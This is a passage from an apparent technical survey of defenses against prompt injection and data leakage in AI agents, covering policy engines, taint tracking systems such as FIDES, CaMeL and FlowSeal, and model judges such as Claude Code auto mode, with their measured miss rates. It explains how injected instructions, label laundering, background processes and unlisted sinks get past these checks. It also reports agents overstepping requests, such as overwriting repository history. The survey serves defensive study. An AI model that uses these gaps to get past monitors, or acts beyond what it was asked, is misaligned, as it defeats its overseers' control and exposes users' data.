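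*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two further problems with Progent. Its firm guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write, and a malicious tool result may cause an update that relaxes the rules. The solver keeps such an update from taking effect unnoticed, but someone still has to reject it.

The Slack rule in the example fixes the recipient but not the message, and this limit matters more for who eventually sees the data. If the summary contained a link with private data in its address, a link preview could expose that data. Progent's conditions can apply to a message's text as well as its recipient, but a pattern can only match what the text looks like. It can't be used to tell whether a number is a salary from a confidential file or a price from a catalogue. AgentDojo does not measure this kind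 of exposure, because it counts an attack as successful when the agent carries out the attacker's task through its tools.

### Limits on combinations of capabilities

Progent checks one call at a time against a policy for the task. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies to the whole session instead, and it concerns what an agent is able to do rather than any particular address. It starts from three properties:

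- The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- The agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- The agent can change something or communicate with the outside.

Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in a session. An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously and needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Meta says the rule was inspired partly by Willison's three ingredients of data theft and partly by a rule from the Chromium browser's developers. The third property in Meta's rule is broader than Willison's outward channel because it includes any change to a system. Saving a file would count, so the rule would have applied to the ReLeak attack, in which Microsoft's servers sent out data from a saved document.

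Meta illustrates the options with an email assistant. The designers could let it read messages only from trusted senders, so an outsider's instructions never reach it. They could run it without access to real private data, so it has nothing worth stealing. Or they could let it read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

The rule is easy to apply early in a product's design and does not require designers to predict how an attack would work. But the last option for the email assistant relies again on the list of trusted recipients, with the weaknesses that ForcedLeak and the file-interface case exposed. In its travel assistant example, Meta recommends that the agent visit only addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones it has constructed. This is close to OpenAI's exact-address rule.

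Meta acknowledges that some useful agents, such as those that work in the background, need all three properties and cannot easily wait for a person. It also warns that people may confirm a warning without reading it. The Rule of Two addresses prompt injection, so it does not cover an agent's own mistakes. The agent that writes the weekly note has access to private data and can change the project page. If it reads only documents by trusted colleagues, it has two of the three properties, and the rule lets it work without supervision even though it could still post Ana's salary by mistake.

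### How broad users' own rules become

Companies can employ specialists to write rules, but many agents also let individual users write their own. Anthropic reported in August that, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting Claude run some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking.

Anthropic reports that 5% of these rules permitted any command and another 43% permitted any command that starts a programming language such as Python. A command's name, like a domain's, doesn't determine who can end up reading the data, and it doesn't determine the command's other effects either. Because a Python program can read files, delete them or send them to a server, Anthropic considers a rule of the second kind essentially equivalent to allowing any command.

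It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, and otherwise about half did. The share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

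Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing most prompts with a model's judgment, so it had a reason to present user-written rules unfavourably. Still, they are counts of users' settings, and a settings file is good evidence of what its owner has allowed. In the new mode, Claude Code still applies users' narrower rules but ignores any rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code.

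A narrow rule protects less than a looser one if people switch it off. A rule that allows one test script instead of every Python program leaves more calls unmatched, and each unmatched call produces a prompt or a refusal. Anthropic found that people approve nearly all of the prompts they see, and it suspects that many do so by reflex. OpenAI rejected a short list of well-known sites for the same reason, arguing that frequent false alarms teach people to click through warnings. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that tiredness with prompts was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

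Narrow rules can block harmless actions, but how many they block also depends on what they test. OpenAI's rule is extremely narrow, since it requires an exact match, yet it lets an agent open any page in a large index without a prompt. This works because whether an address is public is closely related to the risk in question. The first word of a command is only loosely related to what the command will do, so narrowing a rule that tests it blocks many harmless commands along with the dangerous ones.

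Someone who knows about the contractor's emails and the search assistant could account for some downstream effects with a rule that requires approval for every post to the project page. The rule would be correct until someone changed the page's settings, and it would interrupt the agent every week, even when the note only reports that the team has moved desks. A rule that matched the page's address could require approval for every note or for none. To require it only when the note contains the team's schedule, the permission system would need information about what the agent had used to write the note.

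## Tracking data from where it entered to where it may go

In **taint tracking**, the agent's software marks data as it arrives and keeps the marks attached as the agent copies and combines it, so a permission system can trace what went into a note. Each mark, or **label**, records who may read the data or how far the agent can trust it. The method applies Denning's lattice and Myers and Liskov's reader sets while an agent is running.

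### From source to sink

Taint tracking has three steps:

1. When data enters the agent through a source, the software labels it.
2. When the agent combines data, the software combines the labels. Only people who may read every input may read the result, and the result is trusted only if every input was.
3. Before a tool call sends data to a sink, the software compares the labels with the policy for that sink. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

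Suppose the agent writes its weekly note from a salary figure, the team's schedule and an email that a supplier sent to the whole team.

| Data | Permitted readers | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Salary figure | Ana, Ben and Carla | Trusted |
| Schedule | The 8 team members | Trusted |
| Supplier's email | The 8 team members | Untrusted |
| Note made from all three | Ana, Ben and Carla | Untrusted |

The **confidentiality** column shows who may read the data, and the **integrity** column shows whether untrusted text influenced the call. If the agent never opens the email but includes the salary figure by mistake, the note passes an integrity check, and only a confidentiality check can stop it. If the email contains an instruction to delete the project page, following it wouldn't show anyone data they shouldn't read, so only an integrity check can help.

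The check on readers compares a list of who may read the note with a list of who can read the page. The labels from taint tracking supply only the first list. The second has to come from somewhere else, such as the team's membership list. If the permission system uses only the membership list, it will still allow a note containing only the schedule, even though the page passes the note on to the contractor and the search assistant. Labels solve the problem that fixed rules could not, which was finding out what the agent had used. They account for downstream effects only if someone has added the downstream readers to the sink's list.

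### Why labels spread

In an ordinary program, software can track which values were used to compute another. But when a language model answers, any part of the text it read may affect any word of the answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from a cautious rule that gives the model's response the combined label of everything the model read. The label still applies if the model paraphrases or translates the data.

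The drawback is that one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted, along with every later call. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this label creep in *RTBAS*. Costa and colleagues measured its effect on a simple GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo. Even without any attacks, enforcing policies based on the labels reduced the share of Slack tasks the agent completed from 93.3% to 20.0%.

### Hiding data from the planner

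Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to reduce this problem. The main model, or planner, chooses the tool calls. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data and shows the planner only a variable name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents, so the conversation keeps its label.

When the planner needs information from a variable, it can query a second model, which reads the variable but has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable that inherits the labels of the data used to produce it. The planner can also open a variable, but the conversation then takes on that variable's label. To limit the risk, FIDES can force the second model to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, and record the form in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a policy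 may allow it where it would block free text.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. FIDES handles the task as follows:

1. The planner calls the email tool, and FIDES stores the untrusted emails in a variable.
2. The planner asks the second model whether the emails contain a meeting request. The answer must be yes or no.
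3. The planner opens the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the second model to extract the details of the meeting, which go into another variable.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable.

If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the mailbox, that instruction never reaches the planner. The sender can still influence whether the agent creates an event and what the event says. Opening the answer also makes the conversation technically untrusted, so the agent can complete the task only under a policy that allows one bit from an untrusted source.

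Ordinary code, rather than a model, checks each call before it runs. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The integrity policy lets a call with consequences run only if the call is trusted. The confidentiality policy applies Myers and Liskov's rule that everyone who can read a channel must be allowed to read the data sent through it.

The confidentiality policy limits what a prompt injection can disclose, but it doesn't prevent the injection, because an outsider's text may still have prompted the call.

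### What FIDES guarantees

The formal guarantee is called **explicit secrecy**. If the same sequence of operations runs on two versions of a company's stored data that differ only in their confidential parts, the public parts must still match afterwards. An observer who sees only public data then learns nothing about the confidential parts from what those operations write.

This guarantee depends on correct labels and on knowing which stored data each tool can read and change. It also assumes that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. It does not cover what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of calls, their timing or the size of network packets. A stronger property, non-interference, would also cover the choice of calls. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive because it would in effect stop an agent from writing anything public once it had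 read anything confidential.

On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent with no policies. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policies off and none with them on. These counts leave out attacks that AgentDojo misclassified and some that the researchers considered harmless or outside the system's purpose, such as text that made the agent praise a particular destination.

The ordinary agent also stopped every attack once the policies applied to it. The security therefore came from the policies, and hiding data mainly let the agent finish more of its work. The table gives simple averages of the completion rates without attacks in the four AgentDojo environments.

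| Arrangement | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, policies enforced | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, policies enforced | 50% | 61% |

Usefulness fell from 84% to 61%, a loss that Costa and colleagues describe as modest but that would be obvious to anyone using the agent. Some of the loss came from the models, which confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. Since o1 did much better than GPT-4o, and both are 2024 models, current ones might lose less. A better model would not recover all of it, because FIDES blocks tasks in which the user wants the agent to act on untrusted text. Many of the banking tasks are of this kind, asking the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for instance to pay a bill.

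The policies in these tests also protected more against attackers than against disclosure to the wrong readers. For emails and direct messages, FIDES allowed a call that failed the check on readers if no untrusted text had influenced it. For posting a web page, it checked only for untrusted influence. An agent with these settings could publish Ana's salary by mistake if it had read only trusted documents. Costa and colleagues reason that a disclosure in a trusted setting is probably intentional, although they also note that models make mistakes with trusted data. FIDES can require both checks, as it did for adding people to a calendar event, but the results give little indication of how many tasks an agent would complete if every disclosure had to pass both.

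### Planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal, in which a privileged model has tools but never sees untrusted content, and a quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before any data arrives. An interpreter then runs the program, calls the tools and tracks which values came from which others.

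Willison (2025) explains the CaMeL paper's main example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. The program finds the notes, has the quarantined model extract the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.

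With Willison's original design, an injection in the notes could not add a step to this plan, but it could replace Bob's address with an outsider's. The agent would then follow the plan but send the document to the wrong person. CaMeL guards against this with labels, which it calls capabilities. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, which authorise someone to use a file, these describe data. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), they record where a value came from and who may read it. The address inherits the label of the notes. Before the email is sent, a policy written as a small Python function receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns a decision. If the user's policies don't already trust the address, the system can ask the user.

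Data can leak even when a message goes to the right recipient. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a plan that reads Alice's private notes and an email from an outsider, has the quarantined model draft a reply using both, and sends it to the outsider. An injection in the email causes the model to quote the notes in its reply. The plan runs as written and the message reaches its named recipient, so separating the planning model from the quarantined one does not prevent the leak. With CaMeL-style labels, the draft keeps the restriction on the notes, so the permission system can refuse to send it.

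CaMeL's developers claim strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration, under conditions similar to those for FIDES. Nikolaou and colleagues, whose system adopts the same assumptions, list trust in the user's request, the system's instructions and the output of some tools. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL in a small formal language and states a precise version of the integrity guarantee, that changing untrusted data cannot influence any value that tests as trusted. In its example, an email address that the quarantined model extracted stays untrusted, while the subject and body that the planner wrote count as trusted.

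The guarantee applies to one agent at a time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect a group of agents that delegate work to one another, because an injection that reaches one agent may influence another's actions.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. But that result covers only the benchmark's chosen tasks, and a plan written in advance suits some requests better than others. The steps for sending Bob a document are the same whatever the notes contain, while the steps for "Do what Alice's email says" depend on an email that the privileged model never sees.

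Software can also inspect an advance plan before the agent acts. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT translates the plan into a set of states and checks every path through it against rules, such as never sending a direct message to an untrusted recipient. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as a counterexample and tries again. The method may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops. It also leaves rules that depend on reader sets for CaMeL to check at the time of the call, so an advance check would not establish who can read the project page.

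### Masking what an action does not need

RTBAS, which Zhong and colleagues developed mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, lets data into the conversation but hides some of it before each action. A screener picks out the parts of the conversation that matter for the next step. The software combines the labels of those parts, masks everything whose label is more restrictive than the combined one, and then lets the model choose a tool call. If the combined label violates the policy for that tool, RTBAS asks the user whether to proceed.

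The researchers built two screeners. One is a language model prompted to select the relevant parts. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output. It classified 81% of its test data correctly. That would be poor accuracy for a security check, but an error does not let confidential data through, because the model has no access to an overlooked passage when it acts. Instead, an error can leave the task unfinished or, when the screener selects too much, cause an unnecessary prompt.

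RTBAS prevented every targeted attack in AgentDojo and lost about 2% of task performance under attack. Zhong and colleagues also tested accidental disclosure with no attacker involved, which is closer to the weekly note than most of AgentDojo is. In all but one task, the calls RTBAS ran without confirmation were the same ones an ideal reference system would have run without it.

### Trusted destinations in FlowSeal

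People can also extract private data from an agent just by asking cleverly. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied personal assistants that other people can contact, and built a defence called FlowSeal. It keeps a register of protected records, each with an owner and a list of people who may receive it. Code outside the model intercepts every tool call and follows a published algorithm:

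1. If the call reads data, the software runs it and notes which protected records appear in the result.
2. If the call writes or shares something, the software takes the destination and the content from the call's arguments.
3. If the destination is trusted, the call runs.
4. If the owner has blacklisted the destination, the software blocks the call.
5. For any other destination, the software looks for protected records that the destination is not authorised to receive. If there are none, the call runs.
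6. If there are some, a separate model compares them with the outgoing text and answers "safe" or "blocked".

FlowSeal therefore allows a write to a trusted destination before it examines the content. The list of trusted destinations starts with only the data's owner, so it is much narrower than an allow-list of domains. It grows when the owner adds someone or approves a request for access. An approval is meant to cover particular records, but the published algorithm's test for a trusted destination contains no reference to records, so it is unclear whether someone approved for one record would also receive others.

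Skipping the content check is reasonable when the destination is one person who owns the data, but much less safe when it is a page. If Ana adds the project page to her trusted destinations so that the agent can post about her leave, the agent could also post her salary there. FlowSeal would not check the text, regardless of the salary figure's label or the page's 401 readers. Even for an unknown destination, FlowSeal takes the destination from the call's arguments, so it still relies on the named recipient. It has much better information than a fixed rule about what data is leaving, but not about who will eventually read it.

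Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal against three ways of obtaining private records without prompt injection. They compared it with a prompt that tells the agent to verify people's identities and obtain consent. Each figure is the share of sensitive items that leaked.

| How the outsider obtained the information | Instructions in the prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the agent to fill in part of a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
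| Asked the agent to delete false entries from a list, leaving the true ones | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Made the request in one channel and received the data in another | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal kept leaks to between 0% and 3.3% of items across all eight kinds of attack. With it, the agent completed 72.4% of harmless requests, compared with 75.9% under the most permissive of the other defences. In a smaller test of the deletion attack with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the leak rate was 34.7% under a defence that only gave advice and zero under FlowSeal.

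The results depended less on the labels than the design suggests. FlowSeal treats every registered record as tainted from the start, so the labels alone would stop nearly everything, and the separate model decides what can safely go out. When the researchers replaced that model with a rule that always blocked, the agent completed none of the harmless requests. With a rule that always allowed, 24.9% of items leaked in the shared-page attack. The formal guarantee holds unless the model wrongly outputs "safe". The model sometimes missed paraphrases, and in one failure the agent disclosed a health detail that nobody had registered.

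The study did not test FIDES, and how FIDES would perform against these three attacks is still unknown. Shim and colleagues write that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model, but Costa and colleagues show in their algorithm for FIDES that code checks the policy before each call.

### Influence without copied words

In the deletion attack, the agent writes nothing confidential, but the outsider learns which entries are true by seeing which ones remain. A filter that searches outgoing text for private words would miss the leak. Denning called this type of leak an implicit flow.

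If a model reads a confidential file and produces a single word, both FIDES and CaMeL give that word the file's label. Decisions, such as which of two standard messages to post depending on a salary, are harder to label. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels that track data but ignore the order of steps are not enough for every plan. CaMeL defines its capabilities to cover control flow (which steps run) as well as data flow. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which does not cover decisions like the choice of message.

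*Causality Laundering* (2026) points out that an agent learns something about a protected resource when it sees the permission system deny a call, and that this may affect what it does next. Timing can also leak information, and because controls on data flow do not prevent this, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists constant-time execution as future work.

Costa and colleagues reply that explicit secrecy is a practical compromise, which earlier tools for phones and web browsers also adopted. It works well for long documents, since a choice between two calls reveals at most one bit, but poorly when the secret is itself a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the company plans to dismiss someone.

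### Who may relax a label

Combining data can only make labels more restrictive, so unless someone relaxes them, the agent will eventually be unable to tell anyone anything. An untrusted label also doesn't show whether the data is harmful, since an honest supplier's email and a malicious one get the same label. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a decision from data that merely influenced it, and taint tracking records only the influence.

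Myers and Liskov let only the owner of data add readers. Agent systems give this power to various people and programs:

- In FIDES, whoever writes the policies decides, for example by accepting yes-or-no answers from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues also suggest that a company could mark a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. They warn that relying on such classifiers could weaken the guarantee.
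- In CaMeL, users' own policies decide, and the system can ask the user about cases the policies don't cover.
- In RTBAS, the user decides whenever a call breaks a policy.
- In FlowSeal, either the owner of a record approves its release or the separate model finds that the text reveals nothing protected.

The user may not be the data's owner. If Dev asks the agent for the weekly note and the note contains Ana's salary, RTBAS would ask Dev, who has no right to release the figure, whereas FlowSeal would ask Ana.

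Relying on the owner's consent can also reduce legitimate sharing. Shim and colleagues ran a version of their test in which the owner was willing to consent and sharing the records was the correct outcome. With FlowSeal, the agent shared 32.7% of the items it should have shared, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% with the other defences. The researchers attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often, an average of 0.71 times per run compared with 0.92 to 1.01. An agent that asked more often might do better, but as tested, FlowSeal prevented leaks partly by discouraging legitimate sharing.

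Asking the user often is no better. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that people have to write and maintain its policies and may tire of approving requests. Willison finds such policies hard to think through, even after two decades in application security. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes tiers of risk, with looser enforcement for routine operations and tighter for sensitive ones. This would reduce prompts, but someone would have to decide which operations are routine, and a risky one, such as posting to a team's page, can sound routine.

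Someone also has to set the original labels. Costa and colleagues inferred who could read an email from its sender and recipients, but noted that people may have shared it more widely. Zhong and colleagues expect an agent's developers to supply the labels, and call this an open problem.

### Sinks that nobody listed

A label protects data only where software checks it, so a system's designers have to know every point where data can leave. FIDES by default treats an answer to the user as having no consequences and checks only tool calls. But in EchoLeak, the employee's browser sent data out while displaying an answer. Kim and colleagues observe that an interface which previews images or runs interactive elements gives attackers more ways in than plain text does. Costa and colleagues say developers can move the check so that it also covers the final answer. In their tests, the confidentiality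 policy also blocked messages containing untrusted links, because a link can carry data to a website.

Data can also leave after a call has finished. A command may start a background process that keeps running, and a check made when the agent issued the command doesn't control what the process does later. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) identifies 15 paths by which an agent's decisions can take effect. Five of them, including background processes and jobs handed to a scheduler, bypass every arrangement the paper analyses except monitoring in the core of the operating system. Monitoring there covers nearly everything an agent does but doesn't record the contents of what the agent sends, so it is a poor place to compare labels, which describe contents.

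FlowSeal's algorithm sorts functions into those that read, those that write or share, and those that handle consent, and it runs any other function without a check. If a developer adds a tool and forgets to classify it, the tool works normally and nobody gets a warning. Progent instead blocks any call that no rule covers, so a forgotten tool fails visibly.

Labels can also disappear inside a tool. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent with one tool that may send private messages and another that reads sent messages and returns them as public data. If the agent sends a private message to the user's own account and then reads it, the same text comes back without its restriction. Both calls followed their policies, and no outsider has received anything at that point. An agent's memory has the same effect if it stores notes without their labels.

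## A second model that judges or scores each action

A **model judge** is a language model, separate from the acting agent, that decides whether a proposed tool call is safe or scores its risk. It can handle cases that no fixed rule or data label covers. For example, it needs no instruction that salaries are usually private. However, it can make mistakes that are hard to predict, so its usefulness depends on its **miss rate**, the share of harmful actions it lets through.

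### Which calls reach the judge

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, is a well-documented example. It began as an option for people who were tired of approving commands and might otherwise have turned off the checks. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

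Many calls never reach the judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the product's current documentation describe the following order:

1. Claude Code applies the user's deny and ask rules, which the judge cannot override.
2. It runs tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, without consulting the judge. It does the same for commands that match a user's narrow allow rules.
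3. It runs edits to files inside the project folder, because programmers can review those with version control.
4. It sends everything else to the judge, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and tasks the agent hands to another agent.

Web requests therefore get a review even though they appear only to read data. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, quoted one of the default rules at launch, which allowed read-only requests as long as the address contained no sensitive information. This is the right condition for guarding against leaks like ShadowLeak.

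The judge works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no to whether the call should be blocked, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the call, it reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages at launch.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees: harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
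| 52 real calls in which the agent went beyond the request: miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out: miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the product usable, but it also lets through more harmful calls. The 17% is imprecise because it is based on only 52 actions, about 9 of which were missed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

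### What the judge reads and what it trusts

The judge reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to approve something, for instance by claiming that the user already agreed. It also removes the results that tools return, which keeps most injected instructions away from the judge. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address, the judge never reads the file, but it can still block the call that would send the passwords.

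The judge did worse on the overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's text and the tool results. Without the user's messages, it missed fewer harmful calls but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

However, the judge often can't determine where a value came from. In the project-page example, the judge's input would show that the agent had opened the salary file and that the weekly note contained a number, but the judge would have to infer that the number was Ana's salary. Anthropic accepts this drawback in exchange for better protection against prompt injection. A separate check scans tool results for injections and, if it finds one, adds a warning to the text the agent reads.

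By default, the judge trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the code repositories linked to it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the judge treats any other destination, including a company's own cloud storage, as a possible data leak until someone adds it to a list. The entries are ordinary sentences, written as if to a new engineer. A company can also describe where it keeps sensitive data and which audiences may receive it, which resembles a reader set written in prose.

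The judge's own rules have an order of precedence:

- Hard denials block a call whatever the user says. Data exfiltration is in this category, so a user who really wants to send secrets outside has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
- Soft denials block destructive actions, such as overwriting a repository's history, unless an exception applies or the user has specifically asked for the action.
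- Exceptions allow routine actions that would otherwise match a soft denial.

A request counts as specific only if it names the action. "Force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the branch's history, but "clean up the repo" does not.

### What follows a block

After a block, the agent normally continues the task. It receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the decision. If the judge blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person. If nobody is available, it ends the process. Claude Code can also ask sooner, as it did in the failed-upload incident at Anthropic.

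False alarms are less disruptive when the agent can continue after a block, since blocking a harmless call usually leads to just one extra attempt. Claude Code also blocks a call if the judge fails to return a usable answer. This is safer for a permission system, but a technical fault can then interrupt ordinary work.

### Where an upload lands

The early version of the judge had little information about destinations beyond their names. By August, Anthropic had added rules about where sensitive data may go and the repository visibility check described earlier, so the judge can allow an upload to a private repository and block the same upload to a public one.

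The documentation shows that the judge often has to infer whether a repository is public. It assumes the repository is private unless the site's address and the repository's name suggest otherwise, or something it can read shows that the repository is public. A statement from the user counts, but the result of a command that looks up the repository's settings doesn't, because the judge doesn't read command output.

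Assuming that a repository is private is convenient but less cautious when the text is confidential. Other rules limit the possible damage. The judge accepts a private repository as a place for confidential business material, but privacy alone does not justify uploading passwords or personal data. The judge also treats each public site for sharing text snippets as untrusted until a company lists it.

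### People compared with the judge

In August, Anthropic published its case for making auto mode the default. It reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported in March, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most prompts concern safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment in which the right answer was always to refuse.

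A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the judge blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown:

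| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Judge blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Judge allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed everything the judge allowed, they would have caught only 6 of its 116 misses, raising the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Their attention also declined during a session. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the judge's rate stayed the same.

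The testers were not protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did considerably better with an ordinary prompt, refusing 45% of forbidden requests, but half of the requests they saw were forbidden and judging requests was their only task. Together, the results suggest that people are poor at noticing a rare bad request during other work, even if they could recognise one when looking for it.

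The experiment also suits a judge that reads commands, because the danger was clear from the text. The weekly note about the team's schedule would look harmless to both the tester and the judge, so the 89% does not estimate how often the judge would prevent exposure through the page's email subscriber or search assistant.

Anthropic supplemented the experiment with real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and judged whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence of the judge's effect than the experiment provides, because the users of the two modes may have given their agents different work.

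### Tests with planted attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions for a two-week pilot. The three sets of attacks covered general failures, data exfiltration and other safety threats. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the judge, mainly by giving it more context, including repository visibility, the state of the user's uncommitted work and the rules about data.

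Apollo then retested the judge, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. On these, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The unseen attacks matter most because Anthropic could not have adjusted the judge to fit them. If they also began with a miss rate of 12%, the reported changes would give a new rate of about

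0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 7.8%

So the improvement appears to carry over to new attacks, though perhaps slightly less than the combined figure suggests. Since Anthropic made several changes at once, the test does not show how much of the gain came from visibility. The attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted, so 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

### The comparison with Codex Auto-review

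OpenAI has a similar feature called Auto-review for its programming agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) introduced it in April in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, as an alternative to both frequent approval prompts and unrestricted access. A second agent replaces the person who would otherwise approve actions at the edge of the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox and its limits on files and network access stay the same.

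The reviewer receives the planned action and some recent context. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, it can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. Because the sandbox handles ordinary work, the reviewer can focus on actions that cross the sandbox's boundary. This helps prevent exfiltration, but an action inside the boundary can still cause harm without being reviewed.

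Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as the theft of sensitive data or financial fraud.

| Agent | Successful attacks without a judge | Successful attacks with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
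| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Attacks succeeded in 0 of 720 attempts with auto mode and 42 of 720 (5.83%) with Auto-review. But most of that difference came from the acting models, as the first column shows. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even with no judge, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review cut successful attacks from 137 to 42, a drop of about 69%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Auto-review helps than that auto mode does.

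Several other conditions limit the comparison:

- Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7. None of the tested models had faced them before, but attacks developed against an OpenAI model might have given different results.
- Both products used the same browser connection, which Trajectory Labs built. The test therefore left out safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.
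- The ten runs of a scenario are not ten independent attacks. If no scenario out of 72 succeeds, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit for new scenarios of the same kind at roughly 3/72, or 4%.
- Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on 17 July. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the results.

Willison wanted more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude Code's users. Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

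### Outside evidence

*Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) cites an audit, *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), in which a model judge caught only about 18% of the problems on a working agent that takes food and drink orders. The judge assessed the quality of conversations and did not decide whether tool calls could run.

People reviewed the same conversations in full. In one batch they found 9 recurring problems, 2 of which the automatic check had caught. In another they confirmed 23 defects, none of which the check had caught. Zhang, Wang and Lei pooled results across batches to get the 18% and describe it as only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

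The judge had identified many of the problems. In a sample of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected fault in 125. Of these notes, 114 described errors in confirming an order or keeping track of the customer's basket. The scoring form had no category for such errors, so the judge recorded 113 of them under "brand voice". The final check did not use the quality scores, and none of the notes led to a failing result.

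The 18% is therefore not a good estimate of auto mode's catch rate. The study is more useful as a warning about design. Detecting a salary in a message makes no difference if the judge's instructions have no rule about who may read salaries, or if the permission system does not act on the judge's answer. The problems the judge missed most often depended on several turns of a conversation, as the forbidden invoice transfer depended on earlier steps.

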